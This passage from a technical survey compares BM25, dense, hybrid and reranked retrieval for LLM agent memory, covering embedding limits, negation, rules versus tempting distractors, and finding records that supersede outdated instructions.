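In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao separated the effect of retrieval from the effect of how an agent writes its records by testing every combination of three ways of writing (raw chunks of conversation, extracted facts and summaries) and three ways of searching (cosine similarity, BM25, and a hybrid with reranking). On LoCoMo, average accuracy ranged from 57.1% to 77.2% depending on the search method, and they concluded that retrieval mattered most.

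According to a summary of this study, *Diagnosing Agent Memory*, retrieval failures ranged from 11% to 46% across the configurations, and failures to use a retrieved record ranged from 4% to 8%. Hybrid search with reranking roughly halved the retrieval failures. Deng's hybrids gained much less on the same benchmark, perhaps partly because they had no reranker. The two studies also measured different things, since Yuan and colleagues scored final answers and Deng scored the top search result.

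### Limits of a single vector

Some requests need a particular combination of records. An agent about to send a refund might need the refund rule, an exception for one customer and a correction from last week. Dense retrieval needs a query vector that is closer to all three than to any other record in the store.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that short vectors cannot do this for every combination. For a store of n records and searches that return k of them, every possible set can come out on top only if:

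(number of ways to choose k records from n) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

Here d is the number of values in each vector, and γ is half the smallest allowed gap in score between the chosen records and the rest. The proof treats each query as a point on a sphere. Two queries that return different sets must be at least 2γ apart, since otherwise at least one would not have the required gap. Only a limited number of points that far apart can fit on a sphere, and that number grows with the number of dimensions.

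A store of 1,000 records has 499,500 possible pairs. If γ is 0.1, the formula gives a minimum vector length of 6 numbers for all pairs, 23 for all sets of ten and 135 for all sets of a hundred. MiniLM's vectors have 384 numbers, so this minimum does not rule out success in a store of this size.

The bound also greatly understates how many numbers per vector dense retrieval needs. Weller and colleagues tested a best case in which they adjusted the vectors directly, with no text and no encoder, until every pair of records was the top result for some query. With 100 records, they needed more than 18 numbers per vector, while the formula gives 4. They repeated this for larger stores and fitted a curve to the results. Extended far beyond the sizes they tested, the curve puts the limit for pairs at about 500,000 records for vectors of 512 numbers and 4 million for 1,024. It gives roughly 220,000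 for MiniLM, which is more records than most agents store.

Real encoders fail much sooner. Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT from very simple records, such as "Jon likes Apples", and queries, such as "who likes Apples?", with correct answers that cover many combinations of records. Even the best encoders did badly on it. A real encoder has to derive its vectors from language and apply what it learned to new texts, so it cannot arrange those vectors freely as the best-case test did.

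Compression adds to the difficulty, because the encoder reduces every record to the same number of values, however long the record is. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey, calls the resulting loss of exact wording "lexical collapse". The vector for a travel policy that covers flights, hotels, trains, taxis, meals, visas and insurance has to represent all seven subjects, so a query about visas may lie closer to a short note about someone's visa appointment. BM25 scores each word separately and can still match "visas" in the policy, although its length normalisation also favours the short note.

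Weller and colleagues suggest using cross-encoders or several vectors per record for searches that must handle arbitrary combinations. Both take more computation or storage than one vector per record.

### Negation

"Share the guest password with visitors" and "Do not share the guest password with visitors" call for opposite actions, and neither standard method separates them reliably. Suppose the agent searches for "share guest password with visitors". Both records contain every word of the query, but the permission has six words and the prohibition has eight. If the average record has seven words, BM25 with its usual settings multiplies each matching word's IDF by 1.06 for the permission and by 0.94 for the prohibition. The permission therefore ranks first because it is shorter.

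Dense retrieval has a different weakness. The two sentences share a subject and nearly all their words, so their vectors tend to be close. Ordinary contrastive training does little to separate them because most of the wrong passages it uses are about other subjects, and an encoder can learn to reject those without representing "not" precisely.

*NevIR* (2023) tested retrieval methods on texts that differ in negation. Cross-encoders, which process the query and a record together, scored slightly above random ranking. BM25-style word matching and dense retrieval did worse than random, as did late-interaction models, which store a vector for each token and compare these vectors at search time.

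A method that consistently ignores negation can do worse than random. Suppose a test has two opposite queries and two opposite records, and gives credit only if the correct record ranks first for both queries. Random ordering earns credit a quarter of the time. A retriever that ignores "not" returns the same order for both queries, so it gets only one right and never earns credit.

In the 2023 study, adding examples of negation to the training data improved results substantially, but performance stayed below human level. This supports the view that missing training examples explain part of the failure.

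van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the experiments with newer models and added ExcluIR, a set of queries that ask for some things and exclude others. Only cross-encoders and listwise LLM rerankers did reasonably well on both. A listwise reranker receives several candidates in one prompt and puts them in order, so it can compare the permission with the prohibition directly.

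If a store contains ten permissions to share things with visitors and one prohibition, and the first search passes on only five records, the reranker may not receive the prohibition. A somewhat longer list of candidates will often include it, because both methods tend to place opposites near each other.

### Matching the method to the distractor

BM25 works better when the right record contains a distinctive word that the distractors lack, such as a person's surname, a product code or an unusual object. The LoCoMo results show that a weak encoder can rank such a record low. Dense retrieval works better when the query and the right record use different words, as with most preferences in LongMemEval. A hybrid is a sensible default for a store that receives both kinds of query, if the developer has checked that the encoder helps there.

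When the distractors share the query's names and differ only in the answer, both methods do badly, and a reranker helps only if the query contains some clue. A reranker is more likely to help with negation, because it can process "not" together with the words it applies to. None of these methods can identify a superseded record, or one from a source without authority, if the text doesn't indicate this.

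Most of this evidence is about retrieving facts. Deng's queries are about which tool somebody uses, and the questions in LongMemEval and LoCoMo are about what people said or did. In each case the right record contains the answer, so matching records to the question is a reasonable way to find it. But an instruction may govern a request without containing an answer to it. For example, "Check with the account owner before making changes" could apply to a request to update a delivery address, even though the two share almost no words and a stored address would match the request far better.

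## What happens when the rule is abstract and the distractor answers the question?

A rule usually has to cover many situations, so its author writes in general terms, while a request names the particular things in one situation. In tests by the independent developer Self-Correcting Systems, the governing records contained phrases such as "current prescription label", "verifiable named authorization" and "current access matrix". The distractors contained phrases closer to how users talk, such as "heart pill", "25mg", "donor list" and "admin-ish reach".

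Suppose a user asks, "how strong is my heart pill?" The store holds a note, "The heart pill is 25mg", and a policy, "Confirm medication amounts against the current prescription label". The note shares three words with the question and the policy shares none, so BM25 scores the policy zero. An encoder may connect "pill" with "medication" but will still tend to favour the note, because only the note answers the question.

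The rule uses more general words than the request, and another record answers the request directly. A retriever that connected the rule to the request despite the difference in wording could still rank the note above the policy.

*Improve Rule Retrieval and Reasoning with Self-Induction and Relevance ReEstimate* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that the first obstacle involves more than synonyms. One of its queries mentions that environmental law in California mandates recycling. The matching rule is about "Legislation Y" in "Region Z" and concludes that "Person X" must obey the legislation. To connect the two, a system has to recognise California as a case of Region Z and infer that the law applies there, which the rule states but the query only implies.

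### Five requests with tempting distractors

The most direct test of both obstacles together is by Self-Correcting Systems. A language model wrote its five scenarios, each of which has a small store with one governing record and several distractors. The requests are about a medication dose, an old invoice total, the changed Wi-Fi password, the release of donor data and a contractor's access to payment systems. A program, rather than an LLM agent, uses the stored fields of the top record to choose an action, such as "answer" or "verify first".

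BM25 ranked the governing record first in three scenarios, and the embedding model nomic-embed-text did so in one of those three and no others. Two differences are too few to show that BM25 is better, because if two equally good methods differ on two scenarios, both differences will favour the same method half the time. But the result does show that switching to embeddings is not a dependable fix, at least with this model. The developer did not try another encoder, a hybrid method or a reranker.

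In the contractor scenario, the user asks, "what reach does this seat get?" The embedding model ranked a loose remark about the contractor's access above the policy that requires a check against the current access matrix. The remark sounds like an answer to the question, while the policy only explains how to get one.

The program took the right action in four scenarios with BM25 and in three with the embedding model, but one of the BM25 actions and two of the embedding model's were based on the wrong record. The BM25 case was the medication scenario, where a tag on the dose note happened to call for verification. BM25 retrieved the wrong record in one other scenario, and there the program acted less cautiously than it should have.

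An earlier test in the series suggested that search depends heavily on what people store alongside a record's text. In *I Tested Three AI Memory Retrieval Strategies. The Hard Failure Was Semantic*, Self-Correcting Systems used TF-IDF, a simpler relative of BM25, to rank 21 records for ten scenarios. Searching only the records' content found the expected record four times. Adding fields such as type, status and source raised this to six, and adding a few terms describing each record's subject raised it to seven.

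All three versions failed on the request "Can we say the eval proves layered memory works?" The store held a correction against overstating the results of internal tests, which should have blocked the claim. Each version instead selected a correction about unfair baselines, which produced only a warning. Both corrections are about the quality of evaluations, but only the first covers the mistake the user is about to make. The developer wrote the scenarios, the records and the extra terms, and had not released the files when the post appeared, so readers could not check these results.

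### Filtering by type, scope and kind of action

The developer's first repair was a filter. It puts active policies, credentials and corrections ahead of all other records if their labels mark them as authoritative, and BM25 then ranks the records within that group. The filter found the governing record in all five scenarios. Later repairs added more labels, and the developer tested them on the same five scenarios and on a harder set with more competing policies:

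| Scenarios | Method | Governing record first | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | BM25 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| First set | nomic-embed-text | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| First set | Type filter, then BM25 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| First set | Type filter and scope labels | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Competing policies | BM25 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Competing policies | Type filter, then BM25 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
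| Competing policies | Type filter and scope labels, first author | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Competing policies | Type filter and scope labels, second author | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Competing policies | The same, with specificity and kind of action | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The comparison is not quite fair to BM25 and the embedding model, because they searched the labels only as extra text, while the filter used them as conditions. The developer acknowledges that the improvement may come mostly from having good labels, and that another method using the same labels might have done as well.

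The filter also depends on those labels being right, which the developer tested by deliberately corrupting them. The filter still worked when the governing record had no type, the wrong type or no priority, because the record's other labels still marked it as authoritative. When all these labels were wrong, the results fell back towards those of ordinary search. Adding broad or competing policies to the store caused a different error, in which the filter let the wrong policy govern and the program restricted the action unnecessarily.

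To prevent this, the developer added labels that state a record's scope. The label on the donor policy lists "donor", "release", "export" and "consultant" as words that put a request in scope, and "auditor" as a word that puts it out of scope. The developer wrote the first labels after seeing the failures, so for a fairer test, three new sessions of a language model wrote labels without seeing the right answers. All three sets scored five out of five. This suggests that a model can write usable scope labels for a small store, but it is weaker evidence than three independent human authors would provide, because the sessions may share the same habits.

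The policies in the harder set are much more alike. In the donor scenario, the policy on releasing donor data to consultants competes with policies on releasing it to auditors, giving consultants less sensitive data, and sharing total donor counts. The type filter found only two of the five governing records because the competing records were also policies. Scope labels from one model session raised this to four, and labels from another raised it to three.

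Both sets of labels still let a policy on enrolling new devices compete with the Wi-Fi notice. One set also let a policy on completing bank reconciliations govern a request for an old invoice total, although the user only wanted to read a number. The developer therefore added a preference for the record whose scope terms match the request most specifically, and a label for whether a record governs reading, writing or executing. Two new sets of labels then both scored five out of five.

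These last results are weak evidence about other stores, because the developer designed both additions to fix mistakes in this set and then tested them on the same set. The developer calls this the biggest remaining threat to the findings and says the next test needs scenarios written by someone who does not know about the earlier failures.

### A scoring formula that lost to BM25

A later test partly met that condition. Self-Correcting Systems, in *I Tried to Turn Agent Memory Authority Into a Scoring Formula*, replaced the filter with a single score:

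score = relevance + authority + scope + specificity + action type + status − conflict

Relevance is the BM25 score on a scale from 0 to 1. Authority runs from 0 to about 3.5 and depends on the record's type, its priority and whether it requires verification. The next three terms come from the scope labels. The status term penalises expired and superseded records, and the last term subtracts a little when several authoritative records seem to cover the same request. The label terms can add up to much more than 1, so relevance usually matters only when records have nearly equal label totals.

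The formula and the best filter each scored five out of five on the well-labelled scenarios. The developer then wrote six scenarios to break the formula, and each method found four of the six governing records. In one failure, the governing record had no scope label. Its relevance score was higher than the distractor's, at 0.80 to 0.46, but its overall score was lower, at 4.55 to 9.36. The three terms that need a scope label accounted for 4.65 points of that 4.81-point gap. In the other failure, the governing record was labelled with the wrong subject and lost by 6.18 points despite a perfect relevance score.

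Before publishing, the developer had a new model session write six more scenarios, set in IT, healthcare, finance, law and logistics, without seeing the formula or the previous test's results. The developer had also said in advance that if plain BM25 matched the formula, the formula's added terms were not providing the claimed benefit. BM25 found all six governing records and the formula found five. The filter that had been perfect on the competing policies found three, and in the other three scenarios the program answered when it should have been more cautious.

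The formula failed only once, when a user said a case had closed and asked to delete documents under its litigation hold, an order to preserve possible evidence. The formula should have chosen a policy on deleting such documents, but it chose one on reading them. The deletion policy scored higher on both relevance (1.00 to 0.78) and authority (3.50 to 1.75). But the software misclassified the kind of action the user wanted, so it took 2 points from the deletion policy and gave 1.25 to the reading policy, which was enough to rank the reading policy first.

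BM25 may have done well because the governing records in these scenarios used the same words as the requests, as the developer suggests. The deletion policy's relevance score fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, the first obstacle was largely absent. Whoever saves a rule can reduce this obstacle by naming the things people ask about. For example, they could add "pills, tablets, doses, mg" to the medication policy.

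### Sensitive records with ordinary labels

A better search can also lead to a worse action. Self-Correcting Systems, in *Retrieval Found the Sensitive Memory. That Made It More Dangerous*, tested this with three scenarios about credentials and personal data and three about hazardous maintenance work. In each scenario, a sensitive record was mislabelled as an ordinary note, so the program could answer without any check. One of these records contained a contractor's login for a private network. A properly labelled policy in the same store required an identity check before anyone shared such logins.

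The developer counted the sensitive record as the right one to find. In the first set, the filter found it in all three scenarios, but the program took the right action in only one and gave a confident answer in the other two. BM25 and the filter produced the same result in the maintenance scenarios. With the formula, the program found the sensitive record only once in each set but took the right action all three times, because the policy usually outscored the badly labelled record.

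The developer concludes that no choice of weights can produce both the right record and the right action. Much of this conflict comes from how the test counts success. The login answers the question, but the policy is the governing instruction because it should determine what the agent does. A method that ranks the policy first has therefore not failed. An agent that received both records could check the person's identity and then share the login, but the program used only the top record.

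The developer's explanation is also incomplete. The developer attributes the filter's choices to the sensitive records' higher relevance, but for the login, the published score is higher for the policy (1.00) than for the sensitive record (0.74). The danger is still real, because in two scenarios per set, the store contained a policy that required a check, and the policy had no effect on the answer.

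The series later moved from choosing the right record to checking the action itself. *Retrieval Is Solved. Why Agent Memory Still Isn't Safe*, by Self-Correcting Systems, describes a version in which the program compares the agent's proposed tool call with a separate table of permissions. "Take care of the partner setup" sounds routine, but the tool call behind it might send a secret key to an outside company. The check was right in all seven scenarios. It relies on somebody keeping the table accurate, and the developer has not yet settled who may save authoritative records.

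### Rewriting the request as a rule

Larger studies test the first obstacle on its own. Their stores contain only rules, so no note can win by answering the question directly.

Huang and colleagues asked whether an LLM could help the retriever find the rule by guessing what it says. The model reads the request and writes a general rule that might apply, and the retriever searches with that guess. For the question about the heart pill, the model might write, "If someone asks about a medication, they should confirm the amount on the label." That sentence shares several words with the policy, while the original question shared none.

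They used three collections. CLUTRR is about family relationships and ULogic contains artificial if-then rules, while CAIL2018 pairs the facts of real Chinese criminal cases with the law. The table gives recall@1 in per cent, with guesses by Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024:

| Search method | Search text | CLUTRR | ULogic | CAIL2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Original request | 6.7 | 68.9 | 25.3 |
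| BM25 | Guessed rule | 8.1 | 57.2 | 78.9 |
| BM25 | Both | 11.1 | 74.8 | 74.7 |
| Dense | Original request | 2.1 | 30.4 | 9.0 |
| Dense | Guessed rule | 11.7 | 64.8 | 76.5 |
| Dense | Both | 4.7 | 41.8 | 23.5 |

With the original requests, BM25 did better than dense retrieval on all three collections. This agrees with the five-scenario test, and it is based on far more queries. Guessing the rule improved dense retrieval on all three collections and made a very large difference for criminal law.

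Adding the original request to the guess improved BM25's results on CLUTRR and ULogic, probably because BM25 adds up matches from each text. The same change made dense retrieval much worse, probably because one vector then has to represent the particular facts as well as the general rule.

The gains depend on how well the model guesses. With Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, searching with only the guess lowered BM25's score on CLUTRR from 6.7% to 2.3%. The criminal-law result may also overstate the gains to expect elsewhere, because a large model has probably read a lot of criminal law in training and can write something close to the real provision. It can't rely on its training in this way for a rule specific to one office, such as which manager must approve a refund.

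Huang and colleagues, in a paper in the peer-reviewed Findings of ACL 2025, added an LLM reranker that orders candidate rules by whether they fit the facts and would help with the answer. This is closer to testing whether a rule governs the case than a similarity score is. With the larger Qwen model and both texts as the query, the reranker raised BM25's score to 92.2% on ULogic and 86.1% on criminal law. The results again depended on the model. When Llama-3.1-8B reranked the results of an ordinary BM25 search on ULogic, recall@1 fell from 68.9% to 56.7%.

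Retrieving the wrong rules can be worse than retrieving none. On the criminal-law questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 61.5% of the time with no rules, 36.8% with rules found by BM25 and 19.9% with rules found by dense retrieval. With the correct rule it was right 96.4% of the time. The larger Qwen model's accuracy fell less, from 80.1% with no rules to about 73% with rules from either search. An agent's developer therefore can't assume that a few irrelevant rules in the context window are harmless.

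### Rules that nobody could guess

*Beyond Factual Knowledge* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called RuleWorld, whose invented rules defy common sense, which makes guessing almost impossible. In one rule, for example, entering a forest sets something on fire. Some questions need one rule, and others need several at once or in sequence. The score is the share of needed rules found when the search returns exactly as many rules as the question needs.

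With 100 rules in plain English, BM25, dense and hybrid retrieval each found between 51% and 54% of the relevant rules. With 10,000 rules, BM25 found 37%, hybrid retrieval 30% and dense retrieval 22%. When similar rules were written in formal logic, dense retrieval still found 22%, but BM25 found only 4%. So whether BM25 outperforms dense retrieval depends on how the rules are written.

The hybrid was more useful for producing a longer list of candidates. Its first 100 results from the 10,000 English rules included 59% of the needed rules, compared with 50% for BM25 and 46% for dense retrieval. A reranker given the hybrid's list would therefore have had more of the needed rules to choose from, but about two in five would still have been missing.

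Repeated searching did not solve the problem either. Yu and colleagues tried two methods in which a model alternates between reasoning and searching for up to four rounds. Averaged over English and formal rules, one found 27.7% of the needed rules and the other 19.5%, compared with about 22% for a single hybrid search. Both methods used Qwen2.5-7B, and a stronger model might write better queries.

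The paper's own method reached 88%. It adds the rules' vectors to the language model's internal memory and trains small added components to pick out the right ones at each step of an answer. This requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have. Final answers were 57.0% accurate with 10,000 rules from the training collection and 50.2% accurate with new ones, so the method did more than memorize the training rules.

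*RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed paper on agents that use tools, tries to avoid differences in wording by describing both the request and each rule in the same set of structured fields. The system first removes tool rules whose scope does not match the available tools, then ranks the remaining rules by comparing their fields with the request's. *RIMRULE* uses this design because, according to the paper, general-purpose embeddings of the rules' text handle varied wording and fine distinctions between rules poorly.

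### Regulations and statutes

Law offers a larger supply of real rules, and neither BM25 nor dense retrieval is consistently better at finding them. *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Singh, 2026) compared BM25 with five embedding models on 800 questions about four Indian government documents. BM25 did better on the civil service's leave rules and conduct rules, while dense retrieval did better on a large compilation of service rules and on the Right to Information Act.

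Some of the differences were large. In one configuration on the conduct rules, BM25 found 92% of the required evidence in its top ten results, while the embedding model MPNet found 71%. On the Right to Information Act, a different embedding model found 96% and BM25 found 87%. A developer who tested only one of these documents could easily choose the wrong method for another.

These scores are high partly because the questions are easy to match to the right passage. An LLM wrote each question from a passage of the regulations, so the two are likely to share terms. The questions are also about the content of a rule, while a user would more often describe a situation. For example, a civil servant might ask about a watch from a grateful builder when the relevant rule is about gifts from persons with official dealings. Singh did not test hybrids or rerankers.

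Other legal studies suggest that whether BM25 or an embedding model does better depends partly on whether the query and the source share a style. *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (2025) matches passages from the Court of Justice of the European Union to the passages they cite. Both the citing and the cited passages use the court's set phrases, and BM25 did better on four of seven measures than embedding models with no training on the task. For 359 pairs, BM25 found everything and the best of those models found nothing. An embedding model trained on the court's texts did better than BM25.

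*Beyond Case Law* (2026) tests retrieval on Korean questions about statutes, where users' words differ from statutory language. Dense retrieval consistently did better than BM25, and merging rankings by reciprocal rank fusion made the results slightly worse. Following explicit links between statutes improved the results. An office store could likewise link the note about the heart pill to the medication policy, so that a search that finds the note also returns the policy.

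Shared style does not explain every result. In the criminal-law test by Huang and colleagues, the queries were facts and the records were law, yet BM25 did better than dense retrieval before the queries were rewritten. *When Rules Learn* (2026) also finds BM25 ahead of embedding models, including two with legal training, on a Chinese collection of court cases. That study is about finding similar cases, not rules, but it too uses an LLM to rewrite queries in legal terms. These studies differ in language, encoder and kind of query, so they do not support a simple rule for choosing a method.

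### Rules on the right subject that do not apply

Even a model that reads every rule may not recognise which one applies. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared embedding models with LLMs that received a whole collection in one prompt. On AILAStatutes, a task that involves matching the facts of a case to statutes, the best embedding model reached a recall@1 of 23.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best LLM overall, reached 14.5%. Gemini beat every embedding model on the other five retrieval tasks, including questions about consumer contracts.

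Both scores understate performance if some cases need several statutes. But the LLM's low score was not due to a first search that left out the right statute, because the collections had at most 415 documents. In the same study, LLM rerankers helped considerably on BRIGHT, a benchmark where finding a document takes reasoning. The best one raised a strong embedding model's score from 22.3 to 35.1 out of 100. So LLM reranking can help with indirect matches, but matching facts to statutes may remain difficult.

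Returning more rules can reduce the number missed, but it can also lower the share that apply. *Beyond Retrieval Relevance* (2026) tests the retrieval of traffic rules for automated driving and checks how many of the returned rules apply to the scene. With one method, going from 5 results to 16 raised the recall of risk rules from 18.3% to 65.6%, while the share of returned rules that applied fell from 11.1% to 8.1%. With another, recall rose only from 29.3% to 33.9%, and the share fell from 12.6% to 4.0%.

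The study's explanation is that driving scenes keep combining the same few elements. A rule about pedestrians at crossings resembles every scene that has a pedestrian and a crossing, but it may apply only if the pedestrian is stepping out in front of the car. The study's own method therefore checks every rule's conditions against a list of facts about the scene and returns the rules whose conditions hold, instead of selecting rules by similarity. It scores perfectly because of how the test defines a correct answer, so the score doesn't measure mistakes in the facts or the rules. An office assistant could use this method only after its rules, such as "confirm medication amounts against the current prescription label", were rewritten in a form that software can check.

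## Why does similarity search miss the record that replaced an old instruction?

Unlike the note about the heart pill, an outdated instruction once had authority, and it still matches the requests it used to govern. The record that replaced it may share hardly any words with those requests.

A security engineer asks, "Is the prototype pollution vulnerability in lodash still unpatched?", referring to a popular JavaScript library. The best match is the original disclosure, which names the library and the flaw and states that no fix is available. A patch note followed two months later, but it describes a release and a fix "in version 4.17.12". In *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, Bacellar (2026) ranked about 2,300 disclosures and release notes by dense similarity to the question, and the patch note came 420th. An agent that received only the top five records would have no sign that a fix existed.

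### Closure, frontier and TCA

Suppose a store holds three records about the office Wi-Fi. The January record gives the password as "bluebird", the March record changes it to "kestrel", and the May record is a notice that the credentials have changed again and that IT has them. Bacellar writes d₁ ⇝ d₂ for "d₂ supersedes d₁". For this to hold, a rule must let records of d₂'s type replace records of d₁'s type, d₂ must have a later date, and both records must concern the same entity, such as a person, a product or a network. The relation is transitive, so the May notice supersedes both the January and March passwords.

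Finding the current record then takes three steps:

- An ordinary search returns the k records most similar to the query, which form the *anchor set*, A. With k at 1, this might be the January password.
- The *closure* adds every record that supersedes one in the set: cl(A) = A ∪ {d′ : d ⇝ d′ for some d in A}. It now contains all three Wi-Fi records.
- The *active frontier* keeps only the records that nothing else in the set supersedes: front(S) = {d in S : no d′ in S has d ⇝ d′}. Only the May notice remains.

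The search should therefore return front(cl(A)), whereas an ordinary search returns A. These steps remove outdated records but do not select among current ones. For example, if the first search had also returned the note about aisle seats, that note would be in the frontier too, because nothing has replaced it.

Bacellar scores searches by *Temporal Compliance Accuracy* (TCA). A search scores 1 if the answer is right and the results include, for every superseded record, at least one record that supersedes it. Otherwise it scores 0. If the answer is right, a search that returns January's password and the May notice scores 1, even without March's password. A search that returns only January's and March's passwords scores 0, because nothing in the results supersedes March's.

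A theorem in the paper restates this as a test of the results alone. The results pass if and only if they contain the whole frontier and meet the second condition. The proof assumes that only a complete frontier can lead to the right answer, so it doesn't account for lucky guesses.

### Why a better ranker may not help

If k or more records outscore the replacement, it falls outside the top k and TCA is 0. In the lodash case, 419 records outscored the patch note, so the agent would have had to read 420 records to see it. The problem gets worse as the store grows. If 1% of records outscore the replacement, that is about one record in a store of 100 and about 100 in a store of 10,000.

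Bacellar proves that for any cut-off, one can construct a store in which relevance search always finds the old record and almost never finds its replacement. Only measurements can show whether such stores are common.

The most detailed measurements use 159 vulnerabilities from GitHub's advisory database, each with a disclosure and a release note. None of the release notes contains the vulnerability's CVE number, its identifier in the public catalogue of security flaws. A language model wrote a question about each vulnerability without using that number. BM25 ranked the disclosure in the top five results for 97.5% of the questions, but the release note for only 13.8%. MiniLM, the small encoder that Deng also used, ranked the release note in the top five for 27.0%.

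The store's composition probably lowered these scores. Bacellar added 2,000 invented disclosures and no invented release notes, and a question about a vulnerability tends to be more similar to any disclosure than to a release note.

Larger encoders did not improve the results. In a comparison of seven encoders, none put more than 28.3% of the release notes in the top five. Within the E5 family, the score fell from 26.4% to 21.4% as the models got larger, and Bacellar concludes that scale makes the error worse. But that drop is only eight questions, and the same large E5 model scores 25.2% elsewhere in the paper, which is six questions more, so the trend may be noise.

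Rewriting the query did not help either. With a method called HyDE, a language model writes an imaginary release note, and the retriever searches for records like it. Huang and colleagues did something similar with guessed rules. HyDE found only 15.1% of the release notes, because the model can't guess how a particular vendor words a release.

A cross-encoder that reranked the top 20 results from BM25 and the top 20 from MiniLM reached 23.3%. Bacellar explains that the reranker rarely received the release note, but this can only be part of the reason. MiniLM alone had the note in its top ten for 36.5% of the questions, so the reranker received it at least that often and in many cases ranked it below the top five.

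### Looking up later records about the same entity

The two-stage method relies on the fact that the old record is easy to find. For the security questions it works like this:

- BM25 searches for the question and returns five records, which usually include the disclosure.
- A program reads the CVE number in each disclosure's metadata and looks up the release note stored under that number.
- The release notes go to the top of the results, with the remaining records after them.

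In the general design, the program also drops superseded records before the model reads the results. Bacellar tested the method on three collections of real documents. The scores are TCA with five results:

| Collection | Pairs of old and new records | Records in the store | BM25 | Dense (MiniLM) | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security advisories | 159 | 2,318 | 0.138 | 0.270 | 0.975 |
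| Supreme Court overrulings | 122 | 244 | 0.893 | 0.172 | 0.926 |
| FDA drug records | 500 | 3,000 | 0.004 | 0.064 | 0.774 |

The first stage used BM25 for the security and drug records and MiniLM for the court cases.

In the security test, TCA only measures whether the release note is in the top five. The two-stage score is 97.5%, the same as the rate at which BM25 finds the disclosure, because the index already pairs each disclosure with the right release note, so the lookup never fails once it has the disclosure. The release notes don't mention the CVE numbers, so the pairing has to come from outside their text, and in this collection every advisory links to its release.

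BM25 and the encoders did not have that index, so the large gap in the table shows how much a stored link between an old record and its replacement helps, but is little evidence of how good the search methods are. Agents can still benefit from such links. If whoever saves the Wi-Fi notice also records that it replaces the old password, a program can go from one to the other however differently they are worded.

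Search can also find a replacement by the name of what it replaces, as the court cases show. A question such as "Is *Plessy v. Ferguson* still good law and controlling precedent?" names the old case, and an opinion that overrules a case cites it by name, so BM25 can find the new opinion directly. BM25's score of 0.893 is statistically indistinguishable from the two-stage method's 0.926. Dense retrieval favoured the original opinion and did badly, even though the store held only 244 records. Whoever writes a replacement can make use of this by naming what it replaces, as in "This notice replaces the saved password for the office Wi-Fi".

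The FDA test is the hardest, partly because the questions don't name the drug. They ask whether "the drug indicated for" some condition is still approved, and many drugs treat the same condition. BM25 found the right drug's label 77.4% of the time, and the lookup then found the recall notice. But a recall usually concerns particular lots, for example because of contamination, and doesn't by itself withdraw the drug's approval. An agent that treated every recall notice as superseding the approved label would answer wrongly even after retrieving the notice.

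### From the patch note to the answer

Bacellar also gave GPT-4o-mini the search results for the security questions and asked whether each vulnerability had a patch, which they all did. With dense retrieval, the model wrongly said in 39.0% of its answers that there was no patch. With two-stage retrieval, it still did so in 16.4%, even though the release note was almost always in its context window.

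Dense retrieval supplied the release note for only 28.3% of the questions, yet the model correctly reported a patch for 61.0%, so it was right without the note for about a third of the questions. It may have guessed, or some disclosures may mention the fixed version. Because "patched" was always the right answer, a model that said so every time would have scored perfectly. The test doesn't show whether the two-stage method would lead an agent to report patches that don't exist.

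### Two claimed limits

Bacellar also argues that when a replacement has little in common with the query, no search can find the replacement more often than it finds the old record. The proof assumes that a program gets the entity to look up from the old record, but a program can also get it from the query. In a separate test, the security questions named the product and the CVE number. A program extracted both with two text patterns, looked them up in the index and found all 159 release notes without first searching for the disclosures.

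The court cases don't fit the limit either. With BM25 as the first stage, the two-stage method scored 0.836, the rate at which BM25 found the old opinion. BM25 alone found the new opinion more often, at a rate of 0.893, because the new opinion names the old case.

The other claimed limit concerns entities with several unrelated chains of records. The store might hold two records about the Wi-Fi password and six about enrolling devices on the Wi-Fi. A program that knows only entities and dates might follow the wrong chain. Bacellar defines a ratio for this:

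κ = (records about the entity) ÷ (records in the closure)

According to the paper, such a program can succeed in at most 1/κ of the cases where it finds the old record. But the proof treats κ as the number of chains, which can differ from κ. In the Wi-Fi example, the closure of the old password contains two of the eight records, so κ is 8 ÷ 2 = 4 and the limit is 25%. If the six enrolment records form one chain, there are only two chains, and a program that picks a chain at random succeeds half the time.

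The proof also assumes that the program must choose one chain. Suppose each chain has two records, so that κ is 2 and the limit is 50%. A search that returns five records can return all four, which meets both conditions for a TCA of 1. The formula doesn't measure how serious the problem is, but the underlying warning is sound, since a date and a shared subject don't establish that one record replaces another.

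### A benchmark with a guaranteed perfect score

FinSuperQA, a synthetic benchmark, allows more control over the distractors. It contains 12,250 records about employees who need permission to trade shares. For example, an employee might receive approval for a trade before the firm announces a blackout that cancels it. Of the 1,000 questions, 250 involve a single direct replacement like this. BM25 and dense retrieval both scored a TCA of 0 on these questions, and the replacement ranked about 450th on average.

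Another baseline shows that the hard part is finding the replacement. It had the correct supersession links but could only reorder the top 20 records from a dense search. It also scored 0 on direct replacements, because the replacement was never among those 20.

The two-stage method scored 1.000 on every type of question. Bacellar acknowledges that the design guarantees this. Each combination of employee and share appears in only one question, so looking it up returns only the records for that question.

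In a contaminated version of the benchmark, other records name the same employee and the same share. On this version, the lookup by entity and date scored 0.652 on the hardest type of question, in which a record is replaced twice and the second replacement comes from a different source. Adding ten rules about which types of record can replace which raised this score to 0.776. Under one rule, a blackout can cancel an approval for the same share, and under another, an emergency exception can override the blackout for one employee. Across all types of question, the rules raised TCA from 0.911 to 0.942.

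These figures are more informative than the perfect score, because an agent's store usually holds many records about the same person or subject. The figures also depend on someone having written rules for the field, and an office assistant has no ready-made list of which kinds of note can cancel which kinds of instruction.

### Creating the links

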